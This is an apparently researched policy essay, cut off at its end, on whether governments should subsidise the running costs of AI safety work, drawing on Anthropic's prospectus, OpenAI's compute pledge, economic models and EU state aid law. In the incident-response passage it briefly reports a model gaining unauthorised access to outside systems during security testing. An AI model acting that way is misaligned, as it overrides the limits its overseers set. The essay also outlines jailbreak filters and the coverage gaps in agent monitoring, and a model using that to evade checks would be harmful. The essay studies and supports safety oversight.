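# Public subsidies for the running costs of AI safety work, and the limits meant to prevent lasting dependence

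## What are the running costs of AI safety work, and who pays them now?

AI safety work is the testing, monitoring, security, safeguards and research that aim to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Much of it takes place inside frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies pay its running costs, which recur for as long as the work continues: salaries, rented computing power ("compute") and systems that monitor how people use the models. A subsidy is money, or something worth money such as a tax break or free time on a public computer, that a government gives a business without buying anything at market price in return. There is very little practical experience to show whether governments should subsidise the running costs of AI safety, or how they could prevent developers from depending on the money permanently.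 No government appears to run a grant scheme that pays a frontier developer for these costs.

One-off investments are easier to subsidise than running costs because the spending ends. A grant towards a hardened server room can end when the room is built, but a developer has to pay wages and rent compute for as long as the safety work continues. If a government pays half the wages of a testing team for three years and then stops, the developer must replace that money or shrink the team. Subsidies for running costs therefore raise concerns about lasting dependence, which is part of the reason EU law has a separate category, operating aid, for subsidies towards a company's current expenses.

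Investment and running costs are not always easy to separate. Training a filter against dangerous requests looks like a one-time investment, but the developer has to retrain it when attackers find a way round it or when a new model comes out. At a company that releases several models a year, this retraining is effectively a running cost.

### What the money goes on

Safety researchers are the most visible running cost, and the total depends mainly on how many are employed. They study why models misbehave, design training methods that reduce it, and look for ways to inspect a model's internal workings. Pay is only part of what they cost, because their experiments also use the scarce chips that the company needs for its other work. A developer can therefore keep a safety team fully staffed while giving it too little compute.

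Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon or tries to deceive its operator. Developers run them before release, and again when they update the model or new concerns arise. The total cost is roughly the number of model versions multiplied by the number of tests, the number of repeats and the price of one run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl, Kirgis and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or a little under $2 a run. Those runs tested capability, with a modest budget per task. Safety evaluations cost a good deal more per result when they let an agent work for hours or pay human experts to attempt the same task with and without the model. Developers do not publish what they spend on these evaluations.

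Classifiers are smaller models that screen each request and each answer for dangerous content, so their running cost rises with use. Unlike most safety costs, this one has a public figure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden requests. In a test with 10,000 attempted "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), the filters cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to answer requests and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic.

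*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic's researchers, reports a design that cuts that overhead to about 1 percent added compute. A first check, built on the model's own internal signals, uses very little compute and screens every exchange. It passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that uses more compute. If the first check adds *a* to the compute for each exchange it screens, the second adds *b*, and a share *p* of exchanges goes on to the second, the overhead is *a* + *pb*. With invented figures of 0.5 percent for the first check, 20 percent for the second and one exchange in forty passed on, the total is 1 percent.

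A fall of that size within a year matters for anyone designing a subsidy, because a grant based on the 2025 overhead would have assumed a cost more than twenty times the new one. Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. An extra 23.7 percent on that bill would be about $560 million, and an extra 1 percent would be $24 million. These figures are not estimates of what Anthropic pays, since it introduced the filters for its most capable models and not for all traffic, and the serving bill may already include their cost.

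Monitoring agents works similarly but is harder to make cheap. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, writing and running code or using other software, and a single step may look harmless even when the whole sequence is harmful. A second model therefore reads some or all of what the agent does. If this monitor costs a tenth as much per word as the agent, reading everything adds 10 percent to the bill. Reading a tenth of the sessions adds 1 percent but misses most of what happens. Staff also have to review the sessions the monitor flags. If it flags one session in 10,000 and the company hosts a million a day, they have 100 to read every day. These numbers are also invented, because no frontier developer has published its monitoring bill.

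Incident response is the least regular cost. In most months it costs little beyond a team on call, but an incident can be expensive, so a subsidy with a fixed monthly rate suits it badly. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, the company also disclosed cases in which its model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing.

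Security means protecting the models themselves, above all their "weights", the files of numbers that a thief could run without safeguards. The cost depends on how many sites and staff have access to the weights and how capable a thief the company wants to keep out. Ordinary businesses also pay for security, so only part of this spending relates to AI safety, and no developer publishes the split. The published prices for outside help are small. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised its top reward for reporting a security flaw to $100,000 in 2025. Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to the outsiders who beat its classifiers in a public contest that February.

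Some outside testers do not charge. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and compute credits from them. Donors pay its salaries. This arrangement protects METR's independence, but it also means that developers do not pay the full cost of testing frontier models.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

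For years outsiders had to guess at the scale of these costs. That changed in part on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. On the cover, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Safety spending is therefore part of the purpose Anthropic has stated to investors.

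Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion, compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first six months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Its net loss was much larger, at $80.7 billion, but is a poor measure of running costs because about $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic's valuation rose, which increased the value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

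A week later the company reported a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16,956 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The short-notice rentals directly affect safety costs, because an evaluation that uses the same number of chip-hours costs more in a quarter when the company rents compute this way.

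The published breakdowns of these figures do not list safety separately. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* names three main costs: serving paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Serving customers accounted for $2.38 billion of the half-year compute bill. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use, and at most $640 million on free access to Claude. The costs of safety work must be spread across several of these categories. Classifiers run while the model serves customers, evaluations and alignment research presumably fall under research and development, and the staff who handle abuse could be counted under almost any category.

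An outsider could not work the figure out either. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. A government that wanted to pay part of the cost of safety work would therefore need the company to produce an account that it does not currently show to its own shareholders.

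AI companies can also lose sales and time by being cautious. These losses are real costs of safety, but they are not running costs in the sense used here, because nobody bills for them. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, as Nolan reported from the prospectus. On first-half revenue, that would be roughly $0.8 to $1.1 billion that the company stands to lose by enforcing its policies, although not every breach is dangerous. The company also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* in The Indian Express.

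### Estimates of safety's share

Without accounts, researchers have counted things they can see, mostly papers and people.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used software to sort research articles by subject and found that about 2 percent of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, 2024) put the share at 1 to 3 percent of publications and called on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics.

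A share of publications is a poor proxy for a share of spending. It covers the whole research world, which is mostly universities with no frontier model to make safe. An article on a small robustness puzzle counts the same as one that took a month of computing on a large cluster. Most of the running costs described above, such as the cost of using classifiers to block requests, produce no articles. Developers also withhold some safety findings for commercial and security reasons, as they do with other research, so the error could go either way. The figures are evidence that safety was a small academic field in the early 2020s, but they are almost no help in estimating what a developer spends in 2026.

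Headcounts are a closer guide to running costs but depend heavily on who is counting. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists the organisations in the field and estimates the staff of each, giving a worldwide total of roughly 600 people in technical safety work and 500 in policy and other roles. Such estimates are least reliable for the large developers, because outsiders have to infer team sizes from author lists and public profiles.

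Insiders have occasionally supplied numbers. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team, told *Fortune* that the group working on the safety of future, more general AI had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. OpenAI had well over a thousand employees at the time, so the group would have fallen from less than 3 percent of staff to less than 2 percent. But Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and his count leaves out people who worked on safeguards for existing products, on abuse and on security. Including them might make the share several times higher. A subsidy office would have to decide whether to count them, and a company would have a strong incentive to argue that it should.

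A safety team's share of staff also depends on how fast the whole company grows. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reported that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up about 170 percent in a year. A safety team that doubled over the same twelve months would have become a smaller share of staff.

The share of compute is probably the most important of the three. There is no credible published estimate of it for any frontier developer, although there is one famous promise.

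### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment research. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work.

The last three words limited the pledge to the chips and contracts OpenAI had in the middle of 2023, excluding anything it acquired later. If its compute grew tenfold, a fifth of the old total would be 2 percent of the new one. In the announcement, OpenAI also did not say whether the team would get its share at once or over the four years, and it did not promise to report publicly how the compute was used.

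The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the group and moved its remaining members to other teams. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, a *Fortune* article, Kahn (2024) reported that the team never received anything close to the promised amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. His sources were people familiar with the team, mostly unnamed, and no audit has tested their account. OpenAI has not published a figure showing that it kept the pledge.

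The episode is discouraging, and it is the best available evidence on how safety work fares when it competes with products for a developer's compute, though one company in a turbulent year can't establish a general rule. It also bears on any public scheme that fixes support as a percentage. Such a scheme needs to state what the percentage is measured against and over what period, and it needs someone outside the company who can check how much compute is used.

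### Five percent of a compute bill

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 were $8.945 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. If 5 percent of this went on safety work, that work cost about $450 million over the six months, before salaries. No source supports the 5 percent share, which is assumed here only to give a rough idea of the sums a subsidy might involve.

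The table uses the same assumption for other periods. The third-quarter compute figure comes from Sacra, an investment research firm, and fits the nine-month increase that Financial Express reported.

| | First half 2025 | First half 2026 | Third quarter 2026 (three months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn | $16.96bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | $9.86bn |
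| Operating loss | $2.14bn | $0.69bn | $0.57bn |
| 5 percent of compute (assumed share) | $117m | $447m | $493m |

By the third quarter of 2026, the assumed safety bill was running at nearly $2 billion a year. A subsidy covering all of it would have grown almost fourfold in a year, from $117 million in the first half of 2025 to $447 million in the first half of 2026, and would have cost more in the next three months than in those six. A subsidy covering a fixed percentage would have grown at the same rate. The public cost of an uncapped scheme would depend on the company's growth, over which a government has no control.

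The half-year figure rises in proportion to the assumed share, from about $90 million at 1 percent to $1.8 billion at 20 percent, the share in OpenAI's pledge. It also depends on which spending is counted. Five percent of training, research and internal compute alone would be about $300 million, based on the Tom's Hardware estimate.

Anthropic has said that customers want more compute than it can supply, so an hour of chip time spent on safety is an hour it could perhaps have sold. In the first half of 2026, the company took in nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If the assumed $447 million of compute had all come out of serving, the lost revenue would have been around $3 billion. This is a crude upper bound, because safety work more plausibly displaces other research, and the last customer in the queue brings in less than the average one. Still, managers may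 resist a safety team's requests for chips because of the lost revenue, even when the invoice looks affordable, and a subsidy that covered only the invoice might not change their minds.

### Who pays

Developers now pay for nearly all of their own safety work out of general funds. That money comes from customers and investors, in proportions that vary widely between companies.

Anthropic's customers now cover most of the cost of its safety work. According to Nolan, the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, its first half-year surplus on that measure. Close to half its revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Investors supply the rest. By the time of the filing, Amazon had put in about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion. The company was due to receive about $79.4 billion from its public share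 sale in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The assumed half-year safety bill of $447 million is about half a percent of that sum. These figures make it hard to argue that Anthropic cannot afford its safety work, so a case for subsidy would have to rest on something other than need.

OpenAI relies much more on its investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. These figures come from accounts made public by the journalist Ed Zitron, not from an official filing. Investors and lenders therefore had to cover roughly 60 percent of the company's costs that year, including safety work, so its safety budget depends on their willingness to keep waiting for a return.

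Whether the companies will keep paying is disputed. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that more of its talent would have to go into "double- and triple-checking that those AI systems are safe and secure". But Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, judged from the prospectus that the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety in order to look like a normal business (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Both claims are about the company's intentions, and neither is backed by a safety budget.

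The running costs of AI safety work will probably rise. Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" reach the point at which, under its own safety policy, AI is dramatically speeding up progress, and Rijo notes that this would trigger extra safety rules. Governments already pay for some safety work through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which test frontier models on their own budgets. Developers still pay for their own teams, classifiers and monitors.

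## Why would the public pay for a company's safety work?

The main economic argument is that a developer bears the whole cost of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit. If a test stops a company from releasing a model that would have helped someone build a weapon, the company avoids lawsuits and a damaged reputation. But most of the people the weapon would have hurt were never the company's customers, and they pay nothing for the protection. Economists call such a benefit external, and they expect companies to spend too little on anything whose benefits are largely external.

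Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, add that companies and countries can wait for others to do the work and then share in the results, which economists call free-riding. For example, a published method for detecting deception in models helps rivals who paid nothing towards it. This argument applies better to research than to most running costs, since a filter on one company's traffic protects outsiders but doesn't make a rival's model safer.

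### How large a subsidy the argument supports

Let *x* be what a company spends on safety work in a year. One more euro of spending brings the company a benefit of *b*′(*x*) and brings everyone else a benefit of *e*′(*x*). Both fall as *x* rises, because the company does the most useful work first. A company that considers only its own interest spends until the last euro brings back exactly one euro:

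*b*′(*x*) = 1

If everyone's benefit counts, spending should continue until

*b*′(*x*) + *e*′(*x*) = 1

Call the spending that meets this second condition *x*\*. A government that pays a share *s* of every euro lowers the company's own cost to 1 − *s*, so the company spends until *b*′(*x*) = 1 − *s*. It reaches *x*\* if the subsidy rate equals the outside benefit of the last euro:

*s* = *e*′(*x*\*)

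Suppose, with invented figures in millions of euros, that *b*′(*x*) = 20/*x* and *e*′(*x*) = 30/*x*. Without a subsidy, the company spends 20 million. The best level of spending for society is 50 million, because 20/50 + 30/50 = 1. At that level the outside benefit of the last euro is 30/50, so the right subsidy rate is 60 percent. The company then pays 40 cents of each euro and spends until 20/*x* = 0.4, which gives 50 million.

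A 60 percent subsidy on 50 million of safety work costs the government 30 million. The company would have spent 20 million anyway, so 12 million of the subsidy, or two-fifths, pays for nothing new. The other 18 million goes towards 30 million of extra work. With these figures, the company still spends 20 million of its own money, which is 40 percent of the total.

To set the rate, a government would have to estimate *e*′(*x*), which it can't do reliably for harms this uncertain. If *e*′(*x*) were really 10/*x*, the right rate would be one third and the right spending 30 million. A 60 percent subsidy would then lead the company to spend 20 million more than that, on work worth less than it cost.

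This reasoning does not imply an end date. If the government stops paying after five years, the company again bears the full cost of each euro of safety work, and its spending falls back to 20 million. Spending stays up only if something else has changed in the meantime, for instance if customers have begun to pay more for safer models. An end date therefore needs a separate justification. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that a tax credit for safety work expire after ten years, to give companies time to plan and to prompt a review of whether the credit works. Those are sensible reasons, but they do not imply that the external benefit will have gone by then.

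### Racing and the safety tax

Competition can push a company's safety spending below even the 20 million in the example. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) argues that developers who do not bear the full risk may move money from safety to performance, because this raises their chance of being first with a new technology. The paper credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with the idea of a "safety tax", which is not a government tax but the extra cost of making an AI system safe compared with an equally capable unsafe one.

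Suppose that each euro of safety work also loses the company 25 cents' worth of its lead over its rivals. The company then spends only until *b*′(*x*) = 1.25, which is at 16 million. Raising that to 50 million would take a subsidy of 85 percent, assuming that the lost lead is a rival's gain and society loses nothing. If the rival is more careless, society loses too, and the case for such a high rate weakens.

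AI developers are under strong commercial pressure. In September 2026, Mills reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that Goldman Sachs expected more than $7 trillion to go into scaling AI over the next five years, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep improving their models to justify valuations in the trillions. This pressure helps explain why companies might underspend on safety, but it also suggests that a subsidy of a few hundred million dollars would be small compared with what they stand to gain. The choice of recipient also matters, since Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often do harm.

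### When politics blocks regulation

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) argues that ordering companies to do more safety work is largely not an option in the United States. According to the paper, AI companies put tens to hundreds of times more into making systems powerful than into making them safe, though no published accounts can confirm this ratio. The companies keep the rewards and leave the public with the gravest risks, such as a loss of human control. Rules could force companies to bear those risks, but American policymakers see such rules as handicapping only American firms in a race with China. A tax incentive avoids this obstacle because it can make safety research profitable without making capability research (building more powerful models) unprofitable.

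In *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, points out that a senator can vote for a tax credit without having to defend restrictions on American companies. He also expects subsidised research to support later rules. It could produce better tests and establish good practice, which courts could then use to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

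Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's argument depends on American politics staying as they are. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the belief behind those politics, that a country becomes more secure by dropping safety rules to win the AI race, and argues that AI's security risks call for stronger regulation. He may well be right, but Eyal-Cohen and Arbel need only show that policymakers hold the belief. The evidence still favours them on that point, as Mills reported that President Trump had again promised not to stifle AI or slow it down. Their argument is much weaker in the European Union, whose AI Act already places safety duties on the developers of the most capable models.

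Arbel considers incentives compatible with every other kind of regulation. That is true in law, but perhaps less so in politics, because companies could cite their subsidies as proof that they need no rules.

### Making the company pay instead

Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever creates a risk should pay to control it. If a factory pollutes a river, its owner should pay for the filters instead of charging the public. Similarly, a developer chooses to build a dangerous system and takes the profits, so safety work is part of the cost of its product. The table in the worked example shows how much this matters by comparing two forms of the subsidy with a legal duty to spend 50 million. It leaves out administration and the cost of raising taxes.

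| Policy (millions of euros) | Safety spending | Public cost | Company, compared with no policy | Everyone else, compared with no policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent subsidy on all spending | 50 | 30 | +18.3 | −2.5 |
| 60 percent subsidy on spending above 20 | 50 | 18 | +6.3 | +9.5 |
| Legal duty to spend 50 | 50 | 0 | −11.7 | +27.5 |

Society gains 15.8 million in each case, and the only difference is who gets it. Under the simple subsidy, taxpayers and bystanders together end up slightly worse off, while the company gains a lot. A subsidy also makes the risky business more profitable, which may draw more money into it, while a duty or a charge has the opposite effect.

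The usual argument is that nobody knows how to set the right tax on the company instead. A Pigouvian tax, one set to match the harm an activity does to others, requires a measure of that harm. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the problems of measurement, of who ends up bearing the tax, and of "leakage", where activity moves beyond the tax's reach. They conclude that such taxes have to match specific harms. Officials cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe the way they measure smoke. A subsidy is easier to calculate because it can be based on invoices for safety work, but this advantage is limited because an invoice does not show that the work reduced any risk.

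Governments could also combine payments with charges. In an earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), Eyal-Cohen (then writing as Eyal) and Arbel paired credits for safety research with escalating tax penalties, whose proceeds would fund public safety research. Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, describes surcharges for preventable risks and a rule taking credits back from companies whose systems later failed badly. He also reports difficulties the two acknowledge, including the lack of accepted safety measures and the chance that companies would move abroad. The 2026 article still proposes recovering tax benefits from unsafe developers but does not list penalties among its three main mechanisms. This change suits an argument about what American politics will allow, but it gives up much of the polluter-pays element.

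Liability would put the cost on the company without an official having to choose the 50 million figure. If courts made the company pay for all the harm it did to others, it would include the outside benefit *e*′(*x*) in its own calculation and spend 50 million on its own. Mills notes that people who expect a safe future for AI, including Trump, point to civil or criminal liability. Liability is a good answer for ordinary harms and needs no subsidy.

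Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue. Partial liability would still reduce the need for public money. If it covered a third of the outside benefit in the example, the company would spend 30 million without a subsidy. A 40 percent subsidy would then raise total spending to 50 million, at a public cost of 20 million instead of 30 million.

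A legal duty applies before any harm occurs, but a regulator has to know what to require. Arbel doubts that anyone knows enough yet, partly because scores on safety tests tend to rise with a model's general capability, so ordinary progress can be mistaken for progress in safety. This problem is as serious for subsidies as it is for rules, because an official who cannot define adequate testing will struggle to tell which tests deserve public money.

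Arbel concedes the difficulty but thinks it would be irrational for companies to scheme to divert modest safety subsidies into capability research, which they already have strong reasons to fund. He may be right about diversion, but relabelling is easier because a company can report existing spending under a subsidised heading without changing its research.

### Companies that can afford it

Arbel argues that the public should subsidize safety work because AI companies allocate too little of their own money to it. He accepts that they are rich, which is the obvious objection to having taxpayers pay the testing staff of a company with Anthropic's revenue and share sale proceeds. His precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. Those companies had plenty of money but little reason to spend it on small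 groups of patients. He sees the same pattern at OpenAI, which pledged 20 percent of its compute to safety but, by his account, gave its safety team 1 to 2 percent.

The formula supports him on this point, because a company's wealth does not appear in the condition *b*′(*x*) = 1. A rich company therefore underspends for the same reason as a poor one. The precedent is less convincing. Regulators approved hundreds of orphan drugs in the following decades, as Arbel says, but the Act also gave their makers seven years of exclusive sales, so the credit alone cannot explain the result. Successful orphan drugs also bring in revenue, whereas much safety work produces nothing to sell.

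Arbel's answer also concerns whether a subsidy would work, while many people who raise the objection are asking whether it would be fair. Some of them want AI companies to pay the public instead. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* describes a proposed tax on the equity of large AI companies, which would raise revenue and give the public an ownership stake. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill based on the proposal. Funding safety work through a levy on the industry would meet both concerns, because developers as a group would pay for it while each still had an incentive to do more.

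### Paying companies that hold back

A subsidy can reward a company for having done too little safety work. The table shows why a government would prefer to pay only for spending above some baseline. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) describes a credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation that would go only to companies that exceed their previous year's spending. But suppose two companies both raise their safety spending to 50 million, one from 10 million and the other from 40 million. A subsidy of 60 percent of the increase would give 24 million to the company that had neglected safety and 6 million to the careful one. A company that expects such a scheme also has a reason to delay safety work until the scheme starts, or to claim that it cannot do the work without help.

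Legislators could remove the reason to delay by setting the baseline from years before anyone proposed the scheme, but an old baseline soon becomes outdated in this industry. Anthropic's compute costs almost quadrupled in a year, so even if safety's share of them stayed the same, most of its safety spending would count as new. A legal minimum that every company must meet at its own expense would work better, because no company could then gain a subsidy by falling below it. It would also uphold Blomquist and colleagues' principle that treating safety as a shared responsibility must not make leading developers less accountable. But it requires the kind of regulation that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel consider unattainable in the United States.

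### Where the compute would come from

Even with a generous subsidy, a company whose chips are all in use has to take compute from something else to do more safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from the company's customers with taking it from its capability research.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one company during an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. The company's compute doubles every six months. At the start, 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The risk is that humans permanently lose control over AI, and in the main version of the model this risk ends with the takeoff period. A regulator tries to minimize the risk within two limits. Customers may lose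 at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

The risk figures are assumptions. Gan takes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses 25 percent as a lower alternative. He sets the effectiveness of safety research to match a judgment that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent.

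Taking compute from customers reduces their services now but doesn't delay new capabilities. If the compute comes from capability research instead, customers keep their current services but wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when capability research no longer needs its compute and customers might be able to use it. The delay gives researchers more time to learn about safety before each dangerous capability arrives. In the baseline case, a unit of compute taken from capability research therefore reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers.

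Gan compares customers and capability research as sources of extra compute for safety work, judging each by the reduction in hazard per unit of lost service. The better source depends on the share of compute customers could use after the takeoff period. If that share is above 63.5 percent, customers are the better source, and if it is below, capability research is. Gan's main case puts the share at 95 percent, so the extra safety compute should come from customers. If customers could use none of the freed compute, their share would stay at 45 percent and capability research would be the better source.

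If the compute comes from customers' share, devoting a constant share of just under 15 percent of all compute to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 58 percent. Doing more of the safety work early, starting with over a third of all compute, lowers it to 51 percent. From a lower baseline of 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. These results follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts.

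The threshold depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. It can rise above 100 percent if the value of extra service to customers falls off faster than the baseline assumes, and it does so if capability research takes more than about 64 percent of the compute. Capability research is then the cheaper source of safety compute, however much customers can use. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers, and concludes from those figures that more safety compute should come from slowing capability work. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

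Gan also cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, based on rough labelling of the work. Research compute is only part of the total, so if that week was typical, safety research took less than 6 percent of all the company's compute. That is consistent with the 5 percent assumed earlier for illustration.

Gan's two sources do not include public money. His model has no prices and takes the growth of the company's compute as given, so a government in the model cannot buy the company more compute. In practice, a subsidy might pay for extra chips, though this could mean outbidding other users while chips are scarce. It could also compensate the company for lost sales or slower research. A grant without conditions on compute would let the company choose between the two.

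## Does EU state aid law allow a government to cover these costs?

EU law restricts what member states may give to businesses, and it is stricter about aid for running costs than aid for investments. A government could still pay for a substantial part of a frontier developer's safety research, including the researchers' wages and compute. Routine testing and monitoring are much harder to support, except with sums too small to matter to a large company. The European Commission, which enforces the rules, does not appear to have decided a case about a frontier developer's safety costs, so the answers have to come from rules and judgments about other industries.

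### Is it state aid?

Article 107(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits aid from state resources that favours certain businesses, distorts or threatens to distort competition, and affects trade between member states, though later paragraphs of the article set out exceptions. If a ministry pays half the wages of a developer's safety staff and a public computing centre gives the same developer free chip time for its evaluations, each measure counts as state aid only if it meets every part of this definition.

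EU state aid rules apply only if the recipient is an "undertaking", which means anyone who offers goods or services on a market, whatever their legal form. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would therefore not exempt it, and a non-profit that sold testing services would also be an undertaking.

To count as state aid, the support must also come from state resources, through a decision of the state. The wage grant clearly does, and so does free chip time, because the computing centre gives up a fee it could have charged. Grants that EU institutions award directly, such as those from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, are not state aid. Money from the EU's regional funds counts as state resources when national authorities choose who gets it.

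An advantage is a benefit that the company could not have got on ordinary market terms. The whole wage grant is an advantage, and so is the free chip time, valued at what a commercial provider would have charged for it. If a provider charged €3 per chip-hour, 100,000 free hours would be worth €300,000.

Funding for this work can be state aid even if the work is meant to benefit the public rather than the company. In *Italy v Commission* (1974), which concerned a cut in what Italian textile companies paid towards family allowances, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a measure's effects decide whether it is aid, whatever its social aim. Relief from a cost that the law imposes on a company, such as the cost of a duty under the AI Act, is also normally an advantage.

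A measure counts as state aid only if it is selective, meaning that it favours some businesses over others in a comparable position. A fund for AI developers clearly does this. A research tax credit that companies in every industry can claim on the same terms usually does not, so such credits often fall outside state aid control. The American proposals for a tax credit limited to AI safety work would probably count as selective in the EU, since few companies outside one industry could claim it.

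The last part of the definition, an effect on competition and trade, is easy to meet. In *Philip Morris v Commission* (1980), the Court of Justice held that aid affects trade when it strengthens a company against its competitors in trade between member states. AI developers sell access to their models across the EU, so a contribution to one developer's wages would almost certainly meet this part of the definition.

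Both measures are therefore state aid, but they may still be lawful. The treaty lets the Commission approve aid for certain purposes, and the Commission has exempted some kinds of aid in advance.

### Permission before payment

Governments must notify the European Commission of any plan to grant aid and wait for its approval before paying, as the Commission explains in the background to its current reform. The duty to wait, called the standstill obligation, comes from Article 108(3) of the treaty. Once the Commission has a complete file, it has two months for a first examination. If it has doubts, it opens a full investigation, which it tries to finish within 18 months. A developer might release several new models in that time, leaving the tests described in the application out of date.

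The Commission can reject proposed aid. The Legal 500's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a legal news digest published in November, reports that the Commission found Polish support for the expansion of a MAN truck factory incompatible with the rules, so Poland cannot pay it. The rules generally treat support for a one-off expansion like this more leniently than support for running costs.

The same digest describes a case that shows how far the standstill obligation extends. Investors had won arbitration awards against a state that changed its support for renewable energy, and Belgium recognised the awards. The Commission referred Belgium to the Court of Justice, arguing that the awards might themselves be state aid that needed its approval. A government could not avoid the approval procedure for AI safety subsidies by promising the money in a contract and then claiming that it had to pay.

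If a government pays without approval and no exemption applies, the aid is unlawful. National courts can stop the payments at a competitor's request. If the Commission finds that the aid does not qualify for approval, it orders the government to recover the money from the company with interest, generally for aid granted up to ten years earlier. Ireland had to recover about €13 billion from Apple after the Court of Justice upheld such an order in 2024. Even if the Commission later approves the aid, the company may owe interest for the time it held the money before approval.

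Unlawful aid is hard to repay when it funded wages, because the company has already spent the money. A developer that used an unlawful grant to hire 50 testers would have to repay it from other funds while still employing them. Its managers would have good reason to check the legal basis themselves, because the courts rarely excuse a company from repayment for relying on a government's assurances.

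### Why running costs get stricter treatment

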